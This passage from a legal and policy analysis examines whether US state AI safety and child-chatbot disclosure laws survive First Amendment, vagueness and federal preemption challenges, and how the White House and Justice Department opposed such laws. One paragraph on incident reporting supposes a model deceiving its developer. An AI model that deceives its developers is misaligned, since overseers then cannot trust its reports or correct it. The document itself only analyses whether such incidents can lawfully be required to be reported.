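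NetChoice has a better claim to principle, at least on free speech, where it has consistently challenged governments of both parties. NetChoice's *About Us* describes its challenges to content moderation laws in Florida and Texas, and a much older suit against a Maine law on minors' use of online services. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a November 2026 suit over a law that requires websites to show warnings written by the state. NetChoice also raised First Amendment objections to the FTC's draft, although it supports the Trump administration's AI policy.

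However, winning any of those cases would also have saved NetChoice's members money or trouble, so the group's consistency doesn't show whether it was acting on principle or in its members' interest. A better test would be a case in which defending free speech meant opposing something its members wanted, and none of these disputes is clearly such a case.

The opposition of CCAGW and Americans for Prosperity is harder to explain by their members' commercial interests, because both groups campaign for smaller government on many subjects. Their position follows naturally from that belief, but people who share it can still support such a bill. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, defended Utah's bill and warned conservatives in the Washington Examiner not to confuse limited government with "no rules for the biggest players".

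Commercial interest can explain support for these laws as well as opposition to them. Anthropic and OpenAI already published much of what SB 315 requires, and California's law required part of it before Illinois acted. Apart from the audit, a similar law in another state adds relatively little work for them, and it holds competitors that disclose less to the same duties. OpenAI's call for "aligned frameworks" also makes commercial sense, since the company would rather write one safety plan than several.

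## Do the disclosure duties violate the First Amendment?

NetChoice's main constitutional objection to Tennessee's bill is that it would make companies publish opinions as well as facts. In its *Testimony in Opposition to the Tennessee Senate Commerce & Labor Committee* (2026), NetChoice singled out the parts of a safety plan that describe how a company "defines and assesses thresholds" for catastrophic risk and how it "institutes internal governance practices". To set a threshold, a company must judge, for example, how much help with a pathogen would be too much, and it would then have to publish that judgment. NetChoice called such plans "compelled expressions of corporate policy and judgment" and said that courts have applied "heightened scrutiny" to mandates of this kind since the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *NIFLA v. Becerra*.

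Heightened scrutiny can mean either of two tests, one much harder for a state to pass, and NetChoice didn't say which it meant. It also called the duties "compelled commercial disclosures", and if a court agreed that they were commercial, the harder test wouldn't apply. Recent rulings suggest that the First Amendment objection is strong against some of the duties, especially those about children, and weak against others.

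### The three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that West Virginia couldn't make schoolchildren salute the flag, because no official may dictate what citizens profess to believe. Companies have this protection too. If the government could write a company's statements, it could make the company promote official views or argue against itself.

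Yet ordinary commerce is full of compelled speech. Food companies list ingredients, and few judges would put an ingredients list to the same test as a pledge of allegiance. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the three tests that courts use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which few laws can do.
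- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. It comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. The state's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from 1985, is the most lenient. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. A disclosure passes if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome.

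In the narrow sense, commercial speech is speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. Courts also include some statements that only relate to a sale, but they disagree about which ones. A safety plan isn't an advertisement, so to have the plan treated as commercial speech, a state would have to show that the plan gives customers or investors useful information about what they are buying.

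*NIFLA* made it harder for states to rely on the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that the test didn't cover the notice, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that a disclosure can be true and still be too controversial for that test.

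Courts have not settled how controversial a required disclosure can be. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, let a city require phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court reasoned that the warning didn't make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. But courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger.

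Researchers also disagree about how much a frontier model would help someone build a weapon, so a required label warning of that danger might not survive a First Amendment challenge. The combined bills are easier to defend than a label because they wouldn't make a company declare its model dangerous. The company could describe its tests and conclude that the risk is negligible.

### Two reporting laws that the Ninth Circuit blocked

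In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter challenged AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial judge let the law stand under *Zauderer*, but in 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the reports weren't commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

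According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the appeals judges suggested that a state could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. AB 587 went further by making companies address topics that the judges called "intensely debated and politically fraught". California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting provisions.

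Akerman contrasts AB 587 with Illinois's SB 315 because nobody seems to dispute that a company should have a policy on catastrophic risks. The contrast is partly fair, since people argue about whether a given post is hate speech but agree that 50 deaths from a released pathogen would be a catastrophe. However, they disagree about how likely such an event is, and a safety plan has to address that.

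*NetChoice v. Bonta* is closer to the child-protection half of the bills. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to write a report before launching an online service that children were likely to use. The report had to identify risks to children, including exposure to harmful content, and include a plan to reduce them. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the report wasn't commercial speech either, since the act required businesses to "opine on and mitigate" the risk of children seeing harmful content. The court ruled against the requirement even though companies would have given the reports only to the attorney general, on request. The trial judge blocked the whole act in March 2025, and California appealed.

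### Facts about a company's own business

The Ninth Circuit took a more favourable view of drug-price reports in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). When the price of a drug costing at least $100 a month rises by 10% or more in a year, Oregon law requires the manufacturer to report figures such as revenue and profit to a state department and explain what led it to raise the price. The trial judge struck down the reporting requirement, partly because it made companies justify themselves on a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025. It treated the reports as commercial speech because they concerned products on the market, and upheld them under intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the lenient test applied.

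*Stolfi* is probably the defenders' best precedent. A company's explanation of a price increase expresses corporate judgment at least as much as its description of how it tests a model. NetChoice may therefore be right that heightened scrutiny applies to safety plans but wrong that the plans would fail it. One of the three judges, Carlos Bea, would have struck down the requirement to explain prices because he considered the explanations noncommercial speech, though he accepted the requirements to report plain facts such as prices and sales revenue.

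A more recent case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is less helpful to the states. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, wrote one of them, SB 253, which requires companies with over $1 billion in yearly revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. From 2027 they would also have to report emissions by suppliers, customers and others. SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

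The court let California require companies to report their own emissions and purchased energy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), it did so because the reports contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on investors' decisions. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. It also noted that no company had to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy.

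The Ninth Circuit found the other requirements likely unconstitutional. It considered emissions by suppliers and customers too remote from the reporting company's own business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court objected to SB 261 for a different reason, which was that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) reports that all three judges agreed on SB 261 and called the required judgments "value-laden". Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws.

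NetChoice's complaint about safety plans closely resembles the argument that succeeded against SB 261. The business groups in that case called the climate reports "judgment-laden", according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). At the January 2026 hearing, the judges examined the distinction between standardised data and what FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* calls "judgment-driven narrative". A safety plan is mostly narrative, and AI has few standard tests comparable to the established methods for measuring carbon dioxide emissions.

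In this preliminary ruling, the judges decided only which claims were likely to succeed. The trial court must still decide the case itself and whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the rule on suppliers and customers. Even so, the ruling casts doubt on Akerman's June 2026 assessment that SB 315's disclosures fit comfortably within *Zauderer*. That assessment looks too confident because the Ninth Circuit didn't commit to the *Zauderer* test even for disclosures of a company's own emissions.

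### The lawsuit over AI training data

*xAI v. Bonta* challenges California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to post a high-level summary of their training data but not a safety plan. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law lists 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. It also argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

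Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people compare AI models on the market. That reasoning would also help a state defend a safety summary for a model that customers can buy. He was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely used the test outside misleading advertising. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

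xAI had also argued that AB 2013 was really an attempt to root out certain kinds of bias. Bernal rejected this because the evidence came from a supporter's testimony, not from legislators or the text of the law. This is a useful warning for sponsors of safety bills. If legislators said that they wanted disclosure in order to change what models say about politics, a challenger could use their speeches as evidence that the law targeted particular views.

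The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question is fair because almost any fact about a company could help some customer compare products.

According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low" but thought the consequences of a win would be severe. Free-speech lawyers also support the state. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief arguing that governments should have substantial room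 to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

Nobody appears to have brought a similar case against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and no court seems to have ruled on a law that requires AI safety plans. Akerman doesn't expect courts to engage seriously with SB 315 until mid-to-late 2027. The Ninth Circuit's rulings would bind a trial court in California, but courts in Illinois, Nebraska, New York, Tennessee or Utah could reach different conclusions because those states are in other circuits.

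### Which duties are safest, and which are most exposed?

The table ranks the duties from least to most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, based on how well each fits these rulings. Other readers could reasonably rank some of them differently.

| Duty | Closest precedent | Risk that a court blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on false statements | *Central Hudson* | Low |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | *Stolfi*; companies' own emissions in *Sanchez* | Fairly low |
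| Test results for a model about to be released | Companies' own emissions in *Sanchez*; Bernal's ruling in *xAI* | Fairly low |
| Public safety plan | *Stolfi* on one side, SB 261 on the other | Uncertain |
| Reports of child safety incidents | *Sanchez*, on culpability | Uncertain |
| Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | SB 261 | Fairly high |
| Child protection plan and assessments | *NetChoice v. Bonta* | High |

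**False statements.** A state can punish a developer for telling customers about a test it never ran, because *Central Hudson* protects commercial speech only if it isn't misleading. Utah's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect an honest prediction that turned out wrong. The ban on false statements is harder to defend where it covers more than sales claims. If a chief executive wrote in a newspaper that fears of catastrophe were overblown, a court would probably treat the article as political opinion.

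**Critical safety incidents.** A report that someone stole a model's weights on a certain date describes a past event in the company's own operations, much like a report of its emissions. The main difficulty is that a court might not treat the report as commercial speech, because a theft has little connection with any sale. But even under strict scrutiny, the state would have a good argument that it has no other way to get the information. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could estimate suppliers' emissions itself, but a state could not discover a theft by estimating.

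A requirement to report that a model deceived its developer would be harder to defend because the company must decide whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A state could reduce the problem by requiring the company to report only what the model did and letting officials assess the risk.

**Summaries before release.** A model's score of 80 out of 100 on virology questions is a fact about a product that customers are about to use, and so is the number of days an outside evaluator spent testing it. A conclusion that the model poses an acceptable risk of catastrophe is a prediction, and a court might block the requirement to publish it while allowing the rest. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts connected to a product, without making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They also suggest that judges may be warier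 of disclosures that imply a product is harmful, as some test results would.

A public safety plan describes a company's present procedures, so it resembles the Oregon price reports and the disclosures of existing policies that *X Corp.* seemed to allow. But it also resembles SB 261's climate reports, because those procedures deal with uncertain future harms and the state lists the topics the plan must cover.

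The outcome could depend on how much of the plan a court treats as opinion. "We run these 12 tests before every release" is a statement of fact, "We hold back any model that scores above 60%" describes a policy, and "A model that scores above 60% poses an unacceptable risk" is an opinion. A law that required companies to publish only their tests and cut-offs would be much easier to defend, and readers would lose little, because they could infer from the cut-off how much risk a company accepts.

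NetChoice's argument also applies only to the parts of the bill that require speech. The duty to implement the plan mostly regulates conduct, since requiring a company to run a test doesn't make it say anything. But if a court blocked the plan requirement, it might find nothing left to enforce in the duty to follow the plan.

**Risk from internal use.** These quarterly summaries have no obvious link to commerce, because they can cover models that the company hasn't offered to anyone. They also require the company to predict what a model might do. Sending the summaries only to officials probably wouldn't save the requirement, because the reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* also went only to officials. The state would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny. It would have a serious argument that preventing mass death is a compelling interest and that nobody outside the company can assess a model that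 only its employees use.

The child protection plan is the duty most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because California lost a case over a very similar one. Both duties require a company that runs a service for children to assess how the service could hurt them and describe what it will do about it. The combined bills differ in defining harm more narrowly, as death, injury or severe emotional distress rather than exposure to "harmful content", and in covering what the company's own chatbot writes, not posts by other people. A court might find these differences sufficient, but a challenger would answer that a chatbot can hurt a child mainly through words, so the company still has to give its opinion on which words are harmful.

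Reports of child safety incidents raise a different problem. A company must report chatbot behaviour that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing harm if a human did it, and Tennessee's bill would also require the company to explain why the event qualified. In *Sanchez*, the court approved reports that didn't make companies attribute culpability. A company that explained why its chatbot's messages to an injured child met the test would come close to attributing culpability. A state could avoid the problem by asking for the messages and the known injury, and stating expressly that reporting isn't an admission of fault.

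The child-protection provisions may be harder to defend than the public-safety provisions under the Ninth Circuit's recent rulings, although it was easier to persuade legislators to support them.

### What evidence would a state need?

Even the duties that compel commercial speech would have to pass intermediate scrutiny if a court declined to apply *Zauderer*. Preventing catastrophes and protecting children are plainly substantial interests, but showing that disclosure directly advances them would be harder. California had studies linking mandatory emissions reports to lower emissions. No comparable studies exist for AI safety plans, and SB 53 has applied only since January 2026.

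In the climate case, California said it wanted to prevent misleading claims about companies' environmental records. The court rejected this interest because the state hadn't shown that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people. Legislators who want to justify requiring safety plans as a way to prevent misleading claims would need examples of developers that described safeguards they didn't have.

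The frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen companies, which should make it easier to argue that they go no further than necessary. The court estimated that SB 261, by comparison, covers about 2,675. The chatbot rules outside Utah, with their lower revenue threshold, would have covered more companies than the frontier laws.

Companies that defeat a disclosure law under strict scrutiny might then face binding technical rules, which they generally like less. According to Morrison Foerster, the Ninth Circuit held that California could have reduced emissions in ways that restricted speech less, such as by regulating emissions directly. A court could similarly hold that a state worried about stolen model weights could require better security instead of a published description of it.

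That alternative is less available for chatbots, because a rule about what a chatbot may write to a child can restrict speech more than a reporting duty does. NetChoice (2026) made this objection to Connecticut's SB 5, which would have restricted AI companions that put validating a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. It argued that the state would have to decide what was accurate in conversations about religion and personal values.

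### Does it matter that companies already publish safety plans?

Defenders can answer that the largest developers already publish such documents and that the bills would let them decide what to write, which makes the burden look small. A company that describes its risk thresholds in product documents would also struggle to argue that the same description is an ideological statement when a state asks for it. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, both supporters of SB 315, were working to comply with California's training-data law while xAI fought it.

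A company that publishes voluntarily keeps its right to stop. Its disclosures can even weaken the state's case, because the more developers publish on their own, the easier it is for a challenger to argue that the state doesn't need to compel them. Stempel reports that the judges in the climate case said California could have publicized companies' existing disclosures or offered incentives for new ones. California's best answer would be that the companies most in need of oversight are the least reliable about publishing voluntarily.

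Letting developers choose the content of their plans is also only a limited defence. No safety bill dictates the wording, as California did in *NIFLA*. But in *X Corp.* the state lost because it had chosen the topics, even though companies could describe their policies on hate speech in their own words. The topics in a safety plan are less political, which helps the states' case, but SB 261 also left companies to write their own reports.

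Defenders have a better argument in *X Corp.*, which suggests that a state may require companies to disclose existing policies. A law could tell each developer to publish whatever safety policy it uses, or to state that it has none. Developers would not have to make up an opinion to satisfy the state, and few large ones would want to admit publicly that they have no policy on biological weapons. But a company could keep its internal policy thin so that it had little to publish. The state could separately require every developer to adopt a policy covering certain risks, though a court might treat the two requirements together as the same mandate that NetChoice objects to.

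### Are the definitions too vague?

Vagueness is a separate objection, based on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. A law must be clear enough for people to know what it requires and for officials to enforce it consistently. In Connecticut, NetChoice criticized a definition of catastrophic risk that used the same key words as the combined bills. The definition covered any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to serious harm. NetChoice argued that it set no minimum probability and could include almost any capable model, because misuse of a powerful technology is always foreseeable.

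NetChoice is right that the definition contains no probability. One developer might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance material, and another a one-in-a-million chance. But courts have applied foreseeability in negligence cases for generations, and a merely imaginable risk is not material. The casualty and damage thresholds and the listed pathways narrow the definition further. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones, as Akerman noted, but a challenger would answer that they demand more clarity when a law affects speech.

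Uncertainty about the definition also burdens a company less under some duties than others. A developer unsure whether a risk is foreseeable can discuss it in the plan by adding a few pages. Under the deployment ban in Illinois's HB 4705, the same uncertainty could have kept the developer from launching at all.

"Severe emotional distress" is a familiar phrase in tort law, which already lets people sue someone whose outrageous conduct intentionally or recklessly caused them such distress. In its *Testimony in Opposition to the Tennessee General Assembly SJC on SB 2171* (2026), NetChoice complained that the definition of a child safety risk used "explicit tort law language" that plaintiffs' lawyers could exploit. That complaint would be hard to reconcile in court with a claim that companies can't tell what the words mean.

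The better vagueness argument is that the bills compare the chatbot with a human but don't specify what that imaginary person knows. If a girl told the chatbot her age three months ago and asked about self-harm today, the result of the comparison could depend on whether the person remembers the earlier conversation. Legislators could fix much of this by adding a sentence that says the person knows everything the chatbot could draw on when it replied.

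## Can states make these rules, or is this for the federal government?

A state law that respects free speech can still be invalid if it conflicts with federal law or burdens trade between the states too heavily. NetChoice told Tennessee senators that the combined bill would put the state "in conflict with a clear federal policy favoring AI deregulation". Congress can displace state laws by passing a statute, but a president's policy can't invalidate them by itself. Most of the federal opposition to the combined bills in 2026 was presidential policy.

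### What can override a state law

The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state rules expressly, as it did in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. A court can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal statute that doesn't mention state law, for example when a company can't obey both. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so there was little federal law for the public-safety half of the combined bills to conflict with.

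Courts also limit state laws under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Voters had approved the ban in 2018. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns or lose a large market. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for California, rejecting the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses behave in other states.

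The producers didn't claim that the law favoured Californian farmers, so they had to rely on an older balancing test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The majority rejected this claim too, although its members disagreed about why. Four justices would have let the producers try to prove their claim.

The combined bills look fairly safe under *Ross*. They apply the same duties to a developer in Salt Lake City as to one in San Francisco. Nearly all the costs would fall on companies based elsewhere, but that was also true of the pork law.

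A challenger would have a stronger case against duties that have no link to a sale in the state. California's law covers only pork sold in California, whereas Utah's quarterly reports would have covered models that a company used only internally, perhaps in another state. Illinois's HB 4705 would go further, because its ban on using dangerous models could stop a laboratory in San Francisco from running its own model. *Ross* is weaker support for Illinois here, because the court distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions. Illinois could answer that a pathogen made with a model's help could kill people in Chicago wherever the model was running.

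The balancing test would also be hard for opponents to win. CCIA warned of "inconsistent and potentially conflicting obligations", and NetChoice told Tennessee that many state AI laws directly conflict, but neither gave an example. Different rules can cost more to follow even when a company can comply with all of them. For instance, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline has also met the 15-day deadline in Tennessee's bill.

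An executive order is weaker than a statute or a constitutional ruling because it only instructs federal officials. It can tell them to sue a state, use powers Congress has already given them, or attach conditions to grants where the law allows. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this approach with the airline act and concludes that companies' duties under a state law don't change until a court blocks that law.

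### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, after Congress had refused to block state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full text in the Federal Register, makes it US policy to have a "minimally burdensome" national framework and gives officials six main tasks.

| Task | Due | What followed |
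|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | The attorney general created it on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | The department had not released it by late April |
| Notice cutting off some broadband money from states with listed laws | 11 March | The cut-off depends on the list |
| FTC statement on state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 11 March | Still a draft in July |
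| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | The deadline depends on the list |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | The White House published them on 20 March |

The Commerce Department's list mattered most for the combined bills. The order requires the department to identify laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. NetChoice told Tennessee that the state's bill was exactly the type of law the list "was designed to flag". That is a fair reading of the order's purpose, but a Commerce official's opinion that a law is unconstitutional doesn't bind a court.

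Being on the list could still cost a state federal funding, even if it never lost a lawsuit. The order makes states with listed laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows. It also directs agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, estimates that these other grants could total billions of dollars. A legislature might reasonably decide that a disclosure law isn't worth that risk.

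The FCC's task bears most directly on the combined bills, because a federal disclosure standard could replace the states' reporting rules. But an agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and the FCC mainly regulates communications such as telephone and broadcasting. It would have to show that Congress also gave it authority over what AI developers disclose.

Supporters of the combined bills often cited the order's exception for child safety, but it is narrower than many of them assumed. It appears in the section on recommendations to Congress, and it stops the president's advisers from proposing that Congress preempt "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety. It does not stop the task force from suing over such a law or the Commerce Department from listing one. Senator Storer, who relied on the exception in Nebraska, could more accurately have argued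 that the White House had promised not to ask Congress to stop states from protecting minors.

### What the litigation task force has done

The attorney general's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), repeats the order's two main legal theories, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. According to the Center for American Progress, the commerce theory seems to come mainly from an argument the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made in September 2025. LawAI, an AI law think tank, notes that the task force may also use any other legal basis it can find.

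In its first case, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit on 24 April 2026 against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which covered AI systems for decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. The department objected that the law forced AI models to promote ideological bias, while exempting algorithms designed to advance diversity. It didn't use the commerce theory. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's complaint didn't mention the law's effects on other states, and its announcement didn't mention the task force.

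The case did little to settle how far states may regulate AI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that Colorado and its opponents soon agreed to pause the case because legislators might replace the law. By July Colorado had repealed the original rules, although a new federal proposal still cited them as an example of what was wrong with state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The lawsuit may have helped persuade Colorado to repeal them, but legislators were already considering changes.

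In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the department's filing as a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its view of a case. Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota law requires a frontier developer to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes. The laws that do, in California, New York and Illinois, seem to have drawn no federal lawsuit.

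The order may have discouraged some states anyway. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by about midyear. It said federal pressure may have limited how many states acted without greatly reducing the number of laws. The count alone can't show what the other states would have done without the order.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

In recommendations published on 20 March, the White House (2026) asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It proposed that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also said states should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models.

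The recommendations offered little to replace the state laws on catastrophic risk. Under these proposals, Congress would make sure that national security agencies could understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers, but would not create a new federal body to write AI rules. The proposals included no requirement for published safety plans or incident reports. If Congress had followed them closely, developers' legal duty to publish such plans would probably have disappeared.

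The White House asked Congress for some direct federal requirements to protect children, including age checks and features to reduce the risk of self-harm. It also wanted states to keep the power to enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as a ban on child sexual abuse material, which cover everyone whether or not they use AI. The December order had protected "State AI laws" on child safety, which plainly includes laws written specifically for AI. The March wording seems narrower, though one passage mentions "particular laws to protect children", which a state could read as covering a chatbot law.

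### The one-line memo to Utah

The White House's intervention in Utah had no legal force. On 12 February 2026, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The message, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is one sentence long. It identifies no objectionable section and gives no legal reason for opposing the bill.

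The memo came a week after the House set the bill aside, but private pressure may have contributed to that decision. Axios reported that White House officials had urged Fiefia in several conversations over the previous two weeks not to move the bill forward. If that report appeared within days of the memo, the conversations began around the start of February.

Fiefia blamed the memo for the lack of a final vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*. An unnamed White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it couldn't enact child-safety protections, but didn't comment specifically on the memo. That statement is hard to reconcile with the memo, which opposed all of HB 286 and suggested no way to keep the child-protection half.

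The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them when reporters asked. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies doubted that national security was the real motive. He pointed out that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had pushed to loosen controls on exports of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which Toscano considered a much greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

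Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, defended the state's right to act, but mainly on child safety. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that he told a summit in Washington it was "one thing" for a company to develop a model while the country competed with China, but another to sell "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state." He expected the Supreme Court to support him if he intervened in the second case. This argument supports HB 286's child-protection rules much more than its rules on catastrophic risk.

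On 3 March, three days before Utah's session closed, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure. *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, quotes their warning that attempts to freeze state policymaking "risk infringing on states' rights". The legislators described state bills on transparency and children's safety as a targeted response to concrete risks.

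The letter didn't revive HB 286, but other Republicans kept making the same case. Senator Angela Paxton of Texas told NPR she would welcome a strong federal law and disliked a patchwork of state rules, but wanted states to keep their power to legislate until Congress acted. Senator Tracy Pennycuick of Pennsylvania, who sponsored a chatbot bill, was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it took too long.

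### Did Tennessee's bill fit the child-safety exception?

Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a supporter of Tennessee's bill, told the state's AI advisory council on 14 April that the White House had reviewed the text and given feedback, which the version before the state Senate incorporated. By his account, the White House was much more cooperative in Tennessee than in Utah, where it called a very similar bill unfixable.

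It isn't clear which changes the White House requested. StateScoop lists amendments that narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, limited the bill to large companies, required public summaries of safety practices instead of full internal disclosures, exempted academic research, and defined the protections for minors more specifically. Doris had campaigned for the bill, so he had an interest in presenting it as acceptable to the administration. Even if his account is accurate, the White House may not have approved the final text, because officials can suggest changes to a bill and still oppose it.

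The Senate amendment that cut the bill's catastrophic-risk half would have brought the bill closer to the White House's published position, but no public evidence shows that the White House asked for the amendment.

Doris argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions because it focused on child safety and transparency and didn't set rules for how companies must build models. Three weeks earlier, NetChoice had told senators that the exception didn't cover the public safety plan, the catastrophic-risk disclosures or the fines for frontier developers.

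NetChoice was right about the catastrophic-risk half of the bill. The December order's exceptions cover child safety, computing infrastructure, a state's own use of AI, and any topics the administration adds later. They don't include transparency, and the order lists some compelled disclosures as a reason to challenge a state law. Doris's point about model-building helps the bill more under the March recommendations, which oppose state regulation of AI development, because a duty to publish a plan doesn't dictate how engineers train a model. But the Tennessee bill would also have required companies to follow their plans and report on their internal use of models, so Congress could easily define "development" to include these duties.

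NetChoice's case against the child-protection duties was weaker. It argued that they applied only to certain chatbot operators and were therefore not laws of general applicability. That is true, and it matters under the March recommendations, but not under the December order, whose child-safety exception expressly covers state laws on AI.

NetChoice also claimed that the bill broke the White House's principle against penalising developers for other people's crimes. But if a criminal had used a model to attack a hospital, Tennessee could have fined a large developer only for failing to report the incident or ignoring its own safety plan, not for the attack itself.

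Even a clear answer about whether the bill fit the executive order's exception wouldn't have settled whether it was lawful. If the Justice Department had sued Tennessee, it would have needed to show that the law violated the Constitution or a federal statute, not just that it fell outside the exception.

Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, would have enforced the law. He told NPR that the March recommendations were a step in the right direction, but called the administration's earlier plan for a ten-year ban on state AI laws "really, genuinely scary".

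### What would have happened to Tennessee's law if Congress acted?

Tennessee's bill contained two provisions for future federal law that would have worked very differently. One covered equivalent federal incident reporting, and Doris described it as "a bridge to potential federal action". Under this clause, a developer that discovered the theft of its model's weights could report it to a federal office without writing a separate report for Tennessee.

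This clause would have left state officials to decide whether the federal standard was good enough. It covered only incident reports, so Tennessee would still have required companies to publish their safety plans and test summaries.

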